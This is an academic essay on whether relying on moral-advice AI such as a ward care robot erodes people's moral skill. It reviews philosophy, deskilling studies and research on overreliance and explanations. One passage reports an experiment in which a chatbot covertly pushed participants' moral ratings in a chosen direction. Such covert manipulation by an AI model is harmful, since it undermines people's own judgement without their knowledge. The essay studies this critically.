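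Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, describes a loss of this kind. She thinks that most of people's moral views rest on habits, which they could not do without. But habits also make people stop noticing what they do, and it often takes a surprise to make them reconsider. She fears that computers will spare people so much moral effort that their "moral muscles" atrophy and they can no longer question their own society's practices. On the ward, hiding tablets in food may become so normal that nobody finds it strange. A nurse who only confirms the decision has fewer occasions to be shocked by it than one who has to decide each time. Delacroix therefore wants decision-support systems to jolt their users occasionally.

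The comparison with piloting also fails, reassuringly, because a pilot who stops flying gets no practice at all, while a nurse who leaves refusals to a robot still has moral decisions to make about her children, colleagues and friends. Formosa and Ryan make this point against Vallor, and add literature, video games and virtual environments as places to practise moral judgement. Vallor doubts that a simulation is rich and serious enough to produce real virtue. For example, a player who abandons a character can restart the game, and nobody has suffered.

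Practice in the rest of life can help only as far as moral skill transfers from one setting to another. Hovd thinks it transfers well, and accuses Vallor of assuming that military virtue is unrelated to virtue elsewhere. He discusses her example of a virtuous soldier, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson. In the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, American troops murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. Thompson landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers. Hovd traces Thompson's courage to his life before the war. His family valued integrity and denounced racism in segregated Georgia, and he had been a boy scout and an active member of his church.

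One biography cannot show which of these influences mattered, but the massacre supports Hovd's view that experience of war is not enough to make someone act well in it, since the men who did the killing were also soldiers at war. Hovd adds that if only people with such experience could judge military conduct, civilians such as members of the US Congress would not be qualified to oversee an army.

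Vallor does not need the assumption that Hovd attributes to her. She could accept that military courage is ordinary courage in an unusual setting and still hold that people need practice in that setting to apply it well. A kind and honest person who starts work on the ward will want to respect her patients' refusals, but her friendships will not have taught her to tell a settled wish from a passing fear in someone who can barely speak. Thompson could rely on his upbringing because it takes no special training to recognise the murder of children. The decisions that hospitals give to care robots are much less obvious. So step 3 is most plausible for abilities specific to a particular kind of work, and least plausible for a person's general sense of right and wrong. Neither Vallor nor Hovd offers measurements of how fast any of these abilities fade.

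### Why a single act of deference may be defective

Suppose a nurse who has judged refusals expertly for thirty years is working her last shift before retirement. She is tired, and she confirms one override without thinking, simply because the robot recommended it. The recommendation happens to be right. She loses no skill by doing this, and even if she did, she would no longer need it on the ward. If we still think something is wrong with her decision, we must be objecting to the decision itself rather than its effect on her abilities.

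These two complaints are different, though people who worry about moral machines often treat them as one. The complaint about lost skill is a prediction that experiments could refute, and whether it comes true depends on how often people defer to machines and what else they do. The complaint about the single decision is that the nurse adopts a moral view without understanding why it is right. This complaint would apply even if moral skill never faded, so no experiment on skill could refute it.

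The philosopher Alison Hills developed the complaint about missing understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), which is not about machines. Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this, but says she lacks moral understanding, which Hills treats as a set of abilities. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in a similar case where the reasons are slightly different.

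Hills thinks that understanding matters because people need it to justify themselves to others, and because it helps them act rightly in new situations. It also affects the worth of what they do. If Eleanor gives up meat only because of what her friend said, she does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills concludes that adults who can think a moral question through have strong reason to do so rather than defer to others. She makes an exception for people who cannot, such as young children.

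Hills's account also suggests how to tell whether a nurse who has received a reason explanation is still deferring. Suppose the robot explains that a diagnosis of dementia does not by itself cancel a refusal. The nurse can memorise that sentence and repeat it to the patient's daughter, and she would then know why the robot recommended respecting the refusal. Asking her about a patient who is confused because of a fever could test whether she understands the reason. If she has no idea how it applies to him, she is deferring to the robot about the reason as well as the recommendation.

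David Enoch replied to this kind of view in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). In his main example, he is inclined to support a war his country is considering. He supported earlier wars and later came to think he had been wrong. A friend who has judged such questions better than he has opposes this war. Enoch argues that he should defer to her, because someone who might wrong other people ought to keep that risk as low as he can. If he insisted on judging for himself to gain understanding or moral credit, he would endanger other people for the sake of his own character. He accepts that a person who defers lacks something valuable, but denies that this makes it wrong to defer.

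Suppose nurses on the ward judge 90% of refusals correctly and the robot judges 98% correctly. Out of 500 refusals, the nurses would get 50 wrong and the robot 10. If the nurses always relied on their own judgement, 40 more patients would suffer a wrong decision so that the nurses could understand what they were doing, and most of those patients would probably agree with Enoch.

Paulina Sliwa defended moral testimony in 2012 on more everyday grounds. Sensible people ask their friends for moral advice, especially when they suspect self-interest is distorting their view, and we usually think better of them for it. Eleanor's behaviour may seem odd because she has plenty of time to think and doesn't bother. The same criticism applies to the retiring nurse, but not to a nurse who has twenty refusals to deal with in one evening.

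### A perfectly reliable adviser

We can separate the two complaints further by imagining an adviser that everyone knows is always right about a refusal. Many of the usual reasons for keeping up moral skill would then disappear. Nurses would not have to catch the adviser's mistakes or take over when it broke down. Humanising Machine Intelligence adds that AI systems learn from past data and so reproduce past values, and that people need moral skill to update them. An adviser that was always right would not need updating either.

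Even so, the adviser could assess only the facts someone gave it. If nobody has noticed that the patient is dizzy at night, it will give correct advice about a case that differs from the patient's. An adviser that perceived everything relevant would have to watch every patient at every moment, and patients might object. Someone must also carry out the advice, sometimes against resistance from relatives or managers. The nurse's own judgement would therefore become unnecessary long before the rest of her moral skill did.

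Vallor would still regret the loss of judgement. She compares moral skill to handicraft. People are glad that some humans can make beautiful and useful things, and would be sorry if nobody could, even if machines made equally good ones. She thinks moral skill has far more of this intrinsic value. One can agree and still doubt how much weight that value should have against the interests of patients. A potter can practise without harming anyone, but on the figures above, the nurses' practice would expose patients to wrong decisions.

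Hills's complaint also applies to an infallible adviser, since a nurse who obeys one understands no more than a nurse who obeys an ordinary robot. But it does not follow that she should disobey. If she knows the adviser is right and she disagrees with it, she knows she is mistaken, and it would be perverse to act on her own view. Enoch therefore seems right that she should follow the advice tonight, even though she would still lack the understanding Hills cares about. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because the nurse can follow the advice now and work out the reasons for it tomorrow. This would be much easier if the adviser explained its advice, which is a reason to favour explanations that does not depend on any claim about skill.

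Humanising Machine Intelligence suggests a further objection on behalf of the patient. Respecting people may partly consist in using one's own moral skill when deciding something that seriously affects them. The patient might feel, rightly, that nobody had considered her case. A nurse who sits down with her and truthfully explains why the adviser recommends an override would make up for much of this loss, but the nurse would have to understand the reasons to do so.

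In practice nobody has such an adviser, and it is hard to see how people could tell if they did. We can check a calculator because we agree on the right answer. To check a moral adviser, people need good moral judgement of their own, or at least the ability to recognise it in others. Enoch's friend earned his trust because he could later see for himself that she had been right about the earlier wars. If people deferred so much that they lost this ability, they might go on deferring to a good adviser, but they would no longer have good grounds for doing so.

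### Who needs the skill

So it matters that some people keep their moral skill, but perhaps not everyone has to. Patients already depend on a division of moral labour. Ethics committees and courts settle hard questions, professional bodies write guidelines, and most nurses apply the results without being able to give a philosophical defence of them. One could say that the care robot only extends this arrangement.

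Hovd partly agrees with this view. He argues that professional virtues depend on institutions, because a soldier or nurse acts through rules, roles and equipment that partly determine what she can do. He finds it largely unproblematic if knowledge that professionals used to carry in their heads is now built into technology and institutions, but he worries that the institution as a whole could lose it. He therefore thinks that technology is more likely to cause deskilling by changing what an institution can do than by damaging the character of the people in it.

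He illustrates this with sport. In 1951 and again in 1964, American professional basketball widened the lane in front of the basket, which reduced the advantage of very tall players. They had lost none of their ability, but it was worth less under the new rules. Something similar could happen to a nurse if the hospital's new software has no field for a patient's reasons. She still notices the dizziness and understands its importance, but she has no way to bring it into the decision. This differs from the erosion that Vallor describes because the hospital could quickly reverse it by adding the field. Testing nurses' judgment on new cases away from the ward would not detect it.

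Hovd also mentions the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that anyone who can buy a million times more hardware can have a million times more of an automated process. This gives an institutional reason to keep moral skill widespread. A commander who orders a massacre needs many soldiers to obey, and one of them may resist, as Thompson did, but a commander with autonomous weapons needs far fewer soldiers. Likewise, before the robot arrived, the hospital could systematically override its dementia patients only if dozens of nurses each ignored a sensible refusal, whereas now a single software setting can do it.

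The philosopher Avigail Ferdman also looks beyond the individual in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025). In her view, people develop and keep their capacities only in surroundings that support using them, and AI can make those surroundings hostile. This fits Vallor's account better than Hovd's, because the people themselves still lose something. But it changes what we should expect of them. *Rituals and Machines* objects that if we think of virtue as a skill that individuals must deliberately cultivate, we risk blaming them for losses they could not have avoided. A nurse with twenty refusals and three minutes for each cannot practise more just by deciding to. Her managers decide how many patients she has and whether she ever judges a case without the robot.

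Formosa and Ryan think the risk of deskilling is no reason to avoid building moral machines, because a single machine in a laboratory harms nobody's skills. The risk becomes serious only if people hand over much of their moral work, so they should be careful about which decisions they delegate and how often. But Formosa and Ryan also think it would be "morally perverse" to reject machines that became much better than people at some decisions just so that people could go on choosing worse. Their view seems right but incomplete, because it leaves open who would exercise the care they recommend. Each hospital that buys a robot adds only a little to the total amount of delegated moral work, and none is responsible for the moral skill of nurses in general.

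Delegating can even protect judgement. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up. They imagine a commander who expects more threats than she can assess, and who lets a machine intercept incoming missiles so that she can think about the rest. A nurse might similarly leave the simple refusals to the robot and keep her attention for a dying patient. But on any one evening, resting an ability looks the same as neglecting it. The commander also needs good judgement, and honesty about her own limits, to decide what to delegate, and she acquired these before she had the machine. A beginner who delegates from her first day may never acquire them.

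A hospital that wants to keep its nurses skilled at making decisions has to accept some extra mistakes. Humanising Machine Intelligence suggests that people could give input on a random sample of a system's decisions. Suppose the ward gives a nurse every tenth refusal to decide alone, or 50 of 500. With the error rates assumed earlier, she would get 5 of the 50 wrong and the robot would have got 1 wrong, so the practice would add 4 mistakes. The hospital could limit the harm by choosing only refusals where a mistake would do little damage. Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on how many serious errors skilled nurses would later prevent, and nobody can calculate that without knowing how quickly their skill would fade.

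A division of moral labour is easier to defend for judging than for noticing. A few experts can do much of the judging for a whole hospital, as an ethics committee does now, provided that they get enough practice and that newcomers can learn from them. But they cannot do the noticing, because a committee considers only the cases somebody sends it. Only someone standing next to the patient's bed can see that she is dizzy and that her refusal is therefore sensible.

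## Whether relying on machines erodes moral skill

According to the argument, people need practice to keep their moral judgement sound (step 3), and deferring to machines removes that practice (step 4). If both steps are right, a nurse who has confirmed the robot's recommendations for a year should judge refusals worse than she did before it arrived. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by measuring the unaided moral judgement of nurses, or anyone else, before and after such a period.

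Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, mapped 937 papers on technologies from television to chatbots. Of these, 584 reported data, and only 21 of those were about AI. They found mainly conceptual papers and narrative reviews on moral deskilling, with a few systematic reviews and one classroom study. The shortage of empirical work is telling because they searched specifically for harms and had every reason to include evidence of this one. Their search ended in August 2025, and they did not assess the quality of the studies. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the proceedings of the leading AI conferences and found no papers on deskilling of any kind, though their keyword search of titles and abstracts could have missed some.

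### Conversations that change moral opinions

Two experiments from 2026 come closest to a direct test, because they measured people's moral opinions before and after conversations with a chatbot.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people the same twenty moral dilemmas three times. Participants first answered alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a chatbot before answering. They were randomly assigned to a version that argued from moral rules or one that argued from the best overall consequences. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again.

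The researchers scored the answers by a method called process dissociation. It compares how often someone rejects a harmful act when the harm would do more good than damage ("the harm pays") and when it would not:

utilitarian score = rejection rate when the harm does not pay − rejection rate when it pays

rule score = rejection rate when the harm pays ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful acts whose benefits don't outweigh the harm, and 50% of those whose benefits do, has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a rule score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

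The chatbot that argued from rules raised people's rule scores and left their utilitarian scores much the same. The chatbot that argued from consequences did the reverse. Right after the conversations, the two groups' average rule scores differed by 0.90 standard deviations and their average utilitarian scores by 0.98. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 for rule scores and 0.73 for utilitarian scores.

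In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then discussed some of these acts with them and tried, without saying so, to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people had ratings low enough for this comparison. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them,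 but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

Neither experiment measured skill. A person who changes her mind after hearing a good argument may be judging well, and a high rule score is no better or worse than a high utilitarian one. If talking to the chatbots had made people careless about consequences, their utilitarian scores should have dropped towards zero, but this did not happen in either of Lyu and colleagues' groups. People's opinions did depend on which chatbot they got, which is worrying because someone with a firm grasp of the reasons should be hard to push in either direction. But people had that weakness before the experiment. Participants also thought through and decided every dilemma themselves, so they were practising, whereas step 4 is about people who stop.

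The results suggest that a test of nurses' moral skill could be misleading on a ward with a robot. Over a year of reading the robot's recommendations, the nurses may come to share its disregard for refusals from patients with dementia. If an examiner scored their answers by how often they agreed with the robot, or with each other, their scores would then rise even though their moral judgment had worsened.

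### Doctors who look for polyps

Because there is so little direct evidence about moral skill, the case for erosion has to rest on evidence about other skills. Some of the best data come from colonoscopies, in which a doctor slowly withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, is a standard measure of how well the doctor searches.

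Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that had introduced such software to compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers told The Hospitalist that every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the decline was steeper in centres that had started with higher rates.

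This is the best-known evidence that AI erodes a professional skill, but the study's design is weak. It had no comparison centre without the software, so anything else that changed in those months could have caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to be examined with or without AI, so the mix of patients examined without it may have changed. They adjusted for age and sex, which would account for only some of these differences. The steeper fall in the better centres may mean that skilled doctors have more to lose, as the researchers think, but one would also expect it if luck had raised some of the high starting rates. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, therefore treats the finding as a signal that needs confirming.

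A Norwegian trial did not confirm that doctors lose skill after using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

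The trial is weaker evidence against erosion than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before, with an uncertainty range of 0.76 to 1.12. The bottom of that range corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If the doctors hardly relied on the software, the trial can't show how relying on it affects skill.

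Pedersen and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two studies to their timing. The Polish doctors were still using the software on some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Relying on the software may therefore make doctors less careful, but only until they stop using it. Other research has found that doctors move their eyes around the screen less when the software is on, and this habit could carry over to the next examination without it.

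A third study does not fit this explanation well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years after it had installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, they worked both with and without AI during the same period, yet according to Pedersen and colleagues their unaided detection rate did not fall. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could have hidden a small loss. These studies therefore don't settle whether AI makes experienced doctors worse, and if it does, the damage may be temporary.

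A temporary decline would still matter on the ward. If the care robot broke down for six months, the nurses might recover their attentiveness within a few weeks. But the robot is more likely to handle nineteen refusals in an evening and refer the twentieth to a nurse, who then has to judge it unaided while still in the habit of relying on the robot. Her situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones, and she doesn't have a few weeks to recover before she has to decide.

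### Brief declines and lasting losses

A person can do worse without a machine because she has lost an ability or because she isn't using it at the moment. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments showing that performance can drop quickly, before anyone has had time to forget anything.

In the first experiment, people recruited online solved fifteen problems with fractions. One group could get help with the first twelve from a chatbot, GPT-5, which already had the answers, but then lost access to it without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while a group that had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people who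 were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the chatbot.

The second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, removed this flaw by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was larger, at 76% against 89%, and the people who had used the chatbot again skipped more questions.

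In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone, and those who had the chatbot but said they didn't use it solved 89%. These groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who mainly asked for answers may already have been less interested in the task.

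Forgetting doesn't explain the gap, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The people who worked alone had spent that time practising, so part of the gap may be progress that the others missed. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers make people expect problems to take less time, so that working them out themselves feels like more trouble than before, which would explain the skipping. They tested people straight after removing the chatbot, and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Their experiments are therefore evidence about effort rather than gradual loss of skill.

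Gradual skill loss is hard to study in an experiment. The best description of it comes from *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated part of their work. As the accountants came to rely on it, they and their managers grew complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own competence, and checked its results less carefully. Their expertise declined, which made them even more dependent on the software. They remained accountable for the work throughout, and the decline could go on without staff or managers noticing.

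This case resembles the ward more closely than any laboratory study does, because the accountants did skilled work, answered for the results, and worked for years in which their skill could fade. But since it is a case study of one firm, it can show how a loss of skill might lead to further loss, not how often this happens or how much skill people lose. A nurse would also find it hard to break this cycle by herself, since the less she understands about refusals, the less reason she will see to doubt the robot.

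### People who never learn the skill

Most of the evidence so far is about people who could already do the task. A nurse who joins the ward after the robot is introduced doesn't have the skill to lose. The danger for her is "never-skilling", which means never developing the skill in the first place.

There are theoretical reasons to think beginners are more at risk. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that people acquire an ability by attempting something, failing and revising the attempt, and that studying finished products is no substitute. If a machine makes the attempts and the corrections, beginners may hand in good work for years without learning to do it themselves. On the ward, the robot's recommendation is a finished product. A new nurse sees that the robot accepted one refusal and overrode another, but she doesn't attempt the decision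 herself, so she doesn't find out what she would have overlooked.

Some experiments with students also suggest that relying on AI can erode skill. Liu and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. Bastani and colleagues found that secondary-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and Barcaui found lasting losses in undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who learned an unfamiliar tool with AI help understood it less well afterwards.

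But beginners in colonoscopy have not fared badly. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors and concluded that training with the software had improved their later colonoscopies. Six people are too few to be sure, since one gifted trainee could account for the difference. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors also scored slightly higher at the end than at the start. However, their colonoscopies in the first and last phases were about seventeen months apart on average. They might have improved more in that time without the software, in which case it held them back even though their scores never fell. The trial can't rule this out because it had no group that trained without it. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

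Never-skilling is harder to detect than erosion. When an experienced nurse gets worse, a hospital can compare her current work with her earlier work. A beginner who stops improving shows no decline, so the hospital could detect the problem only by comparing her with beginners who trained without the robot. That comparison will be impossible once every ward has a robot.

The difference between the pupils and the trainee doctors may come from how much the machine left them to do. The pupils could get a whole answer from the chatbot. The trainees still had to steer the camera, examine the bowel and decide what to do about each box on the screen, and they could often see for themselves whether a box contained a polyp. A care robot that drew a nurse's attention to a patient's dizziness would be more like the polyp software, while one that told her to override the refusal would be more like a chatbot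 that gives the answer.

### From polyps and fractions to refusals

None of these studies measured moral skill, so their relevance to it depends on which part of the skill we consider.

The colonoscopy results apply best to the skill of noticing. A doctor who expects a box to appear around every polyp may look less carefully at the rest of the bowel, much as a nurse may overlook patients who are not on the robot's list. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor knows what a polyp looks like, while morally important signs don't all look alike. A machine is therefore more likely to miss them, which makes it worse if the nurse stops looking.

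Liu and colleagues' results are about effort. It takes patience to find out why someone who can barely speak is refusing a tablet, and a nurse who is used to getting an answer in a second may give up sooner. But the people in those experiments had no reason to persist, because they earned the same whether or not they solved a problem and the researchers told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. Concern for a frightened patient should keep many nurses trying where a participant would have pressed "skip", though perhaps not at the end of a shift with twenty refusals.

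The evidence is thinnest for judgement itself, and the colonoscopy studies could understate or overstate how much of it is lost. A doctor using the polyp software still carries out the whole examination and could find every polyp without help, whereas the care robot relieves a nurse of weighing the patient's reasons at all. The nurse therefore loses more practice, so if the small decline in Poland was real, the decline on the ward could be larger. But a nurse still makes moral decisions outside work, while a doctor looks for polyps only at work. Those decisions should protect the nurse's general sense of right and wrong, though perhaps not the judgement specific to her ward.

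Accounting may be a better guide to moral judgement than colonoscopy, because accountants also apply general principles to particular cases and often get no quick sign that they were wrong. But someone can check an accountant's work against written standards years later. A decline in a nurse's moral judgement could go unnoticed for longer, since even her colleagues might disagree about which of her decisions were mistakes.

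This evidence makes it reasonable to expect that nurses who use the robot every day will be less attentive without it. A permanent loss of judgement in experienced nurses is less certain, because nobody has shown such a loss even in detecting polyps. Nurses who train with a robot that gives them finished answers are a greater worry, although the evidence for that comes from mathematics, coursework and programming. Step 4 is therefore plausible, particularly for beginners, but the size of the effect on moral skill is unknown.

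Hospitals could learn more than researchers now know, but only if managers test their nurses on a set of prepared cases before the robot arrives. Otherwise they will have nothing to compare later results with. Budzyń and colleagues could look back at past results because clinics record what a colonoscopy finds, but no hospital counts misjudged refusals.

### A population with fewer cooperative people

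Moral behaviour could also decline while every individual keeps all her moral skill. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, November 2026) describes a mathematical model of how this could happen. The model concerns what people want rather than how well they judge.

Suppose two strangers agree to swap goods by post, and each can send either the goods or an empty box. If both are honest, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the victim gets 0. These numbers are invented, but they fit the model. Selfish people care only about these gains, so they always cheat. Conditional cooperators also value an honest exchange for its own sake, which we can count as an extra 3. An honest exchange is then worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by cheating an honest partner, so with these numbers they want to be honest as long as the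 other person is at least 50% likely to be honest too.

Nobody can tell which type a stranger is. If 40% of people are conditional cooperators, a stranger is probably selfish, so even the conditional cooperators cheat to protect themselves. Everyone gets 1, just as they would if everyone were selfish.

Now suppose people trade through AI agents, and everyone can see which agent a stranger uses. A moral AI can only send the goods, while an unconstrained AI leaves the choice to its user. Anyone who meets a stranger with a moral AI therefore knows that the goods will come. A conditional cooperator responds by sending hers, while a selfish person sends an empty box. With these numbers, the model has an equilibrium in which 70% of the conditional cooperators choose the moral AI and all the selfish people choose the unconstrained one. Conditional cooperators then gain about 1.3 on average, not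 counting the extra value they place on honesty, and selfish people gain about 2.1. Both are better off than before, but selfish people benefit more because they can exploit those who have given up the option of cheating.

Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher gains becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls, and users of the moral AI meet more cheats. When the share has fallen from 40% to about 17%, people no longer gain from using the moral AI, and they abandon it. Everyone cheats again, as they did at the start, but now fewer than half as many people would rather be honest.

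This loss is different from the erosion of moral skill. Ao and Wu say that the effect is evolutionary and does not wear down anyone's moral preferences. No one in the model becomes less honest or worse at telling right from wrong, and a selfish trader may understand perfectly well that he is cheating someone. The model also isn't based on data, and its central assumption, that people simply copy whoever earns most, is doubtful in many settings. Parents, schools and laws also influence how many people are willing to cooperate. The model applies better to trade between strangers than to a ward, where a patient can't profit by exploiting a robot that treats her well.

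If the mechanism did operate, explanations would not stop it, because everyone in the model already knows exactly what each AI can and can't do. Letting people refuse to deal with anyone who has an unconstrained AI could help. When Ao and Wu add this option, one possible outcome is that selfish people and conditional cooperators both adopt the moral AI and gain equally, so the share of conditional cooperators stops falling. In other possible outcomes, selfish people still do better.

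## Whether explanations reduce overreliance

Step 5 of the argument, that explanations keep a person judging, assumes that a nurse examines an explained recommendation before she confirms it. This assumption is easier to test than a gradual loss of skill. Researchers can plant mistakes in a machine's advice and count how many mistakes people catch with and without an explanation. Most of these experiments are about mazes, incomes or calories, and only a few involve moral questions.

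### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

A person relies on a machine appropriately if she follows its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of the machine's wrong answers that people accept. If the care robot makes ten wrong recommendations and a nurse confirms eight of them, her overreliance is 80%, no matter how many right ones she confirms.

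Researchers can also combine both kinds of success into a single rate of appropriate reliance, but this can hide what an explanation did. Suppose the robot makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. These figures are invented:

| | Right recommendations followed (of 90) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 10) | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 6 | 76% |
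| Explanation A | 81 | 7 | 84% |
| Explanation B | 72 | 1 | 81% |

Explanation A has the best overall score even though nurses who read it miss more of the robot's mistakes than nurses who read nothing. It makes nurses follow the robot more often, which raises the score because the robot is usually right. A hospital that wanted the fewest errors overall would choose A. But only the results for B suggest that nurses are examining the recommendations, so step 5 needs explanations like B.

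### From calories to mazes

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for overreliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability, for example through explanations. The second kind looked promising because a bad explanation might alert people to a bad recommendation.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 on tasks that people and the machine did about equally well, so that participants could not succeed just by copying a better machine. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, people given explanations performed no better than people given only the machine's predictions. The explanations, even those written by humans, seemed to make people follow the machine more often whether it was right or wrong.

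Also in 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested a remedy from the first family called cognitive forcing. It makes people think before they can use the advice, for instance by having them decide first or wait. Participants estimated the calories in photographed meals with the help of an AI that explained its answers by listing ingredients. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but it also made people reject more of the correct advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a hospital might struggle to keep such a system in use.

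Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them was too much work. For example, estimating the calories in each ingredient is about as hard as estimating them for the whole meal. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, people may well skip it and accept the answer.

To test this, they asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes the highlighting made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance. In further experiments, people overrelied on the AI less when explanations were easier to follow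 and when correct answers earned more money.

So explanations can get people to check, but the mazes were unusually favourable because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw that anyone could recognise. A fluent paragraph about missed doses contains no such flaw. A nurse might find one in the statement that a refusal carries little weight because the patient has dementia, but only if she knew that a diagnosis doesn't settle the matter and the explanation faithfully described how the system reached its answer.

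### When a check is worth making

A simple calculation in the spirit of Vasconcelos and colleagues' account shows how an explanation can either encourage checking or discourage it. A check is worth making if

cost of the check < chance the machine is wrong × chance the check finds the mistake × loss if nobody finds it

Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot is wrong 5% of the time, a check finds 40% of its mistakes, and each mistake that gets through does 100 units of harm. A check then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.40 × 100 = 2 units of harm. If the effort of checking is equivalent to 3 units of harm, a sensible nurse skips it.

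An explanation that shows her where to look might reduce the cost of checking to 1, and then she would check. But suppose it is also so well written that she comes to believe the robot is right 99% of the time. The gain from checking now seems to be only 0.01 × 0.40 × 100 = 0.4, so she skips the check again. The robot is no more reliable than before, so a check would still gain 2 and cost only 1. Skipping it is now a mistake, which it wasn't without the explanation.

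An explanation could also help without reducing the effort of checking. If it raised the chance of finding a mistake from 40% to 80%, the gain would be 4, which would justify a check that took 3 units of effort.

Few nurses would do this sum, but the effort of checking clearly affects what people do, as it did in the mazes and in the Dutch pandemic simulation. The nurse also does the work of checking, while most of the harm from a missed error falls on the patient, so a nurse who is indifferent to patients will check too little. Accountability can give the nurse more reason to check. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes work by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer errors from following a machine when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding them accountable for a different part of the task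 did not help.

### Newer experiments

Recent results mostly resemble explanation A. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 320 people short tables of facts and asked them to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. Three-quarters also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

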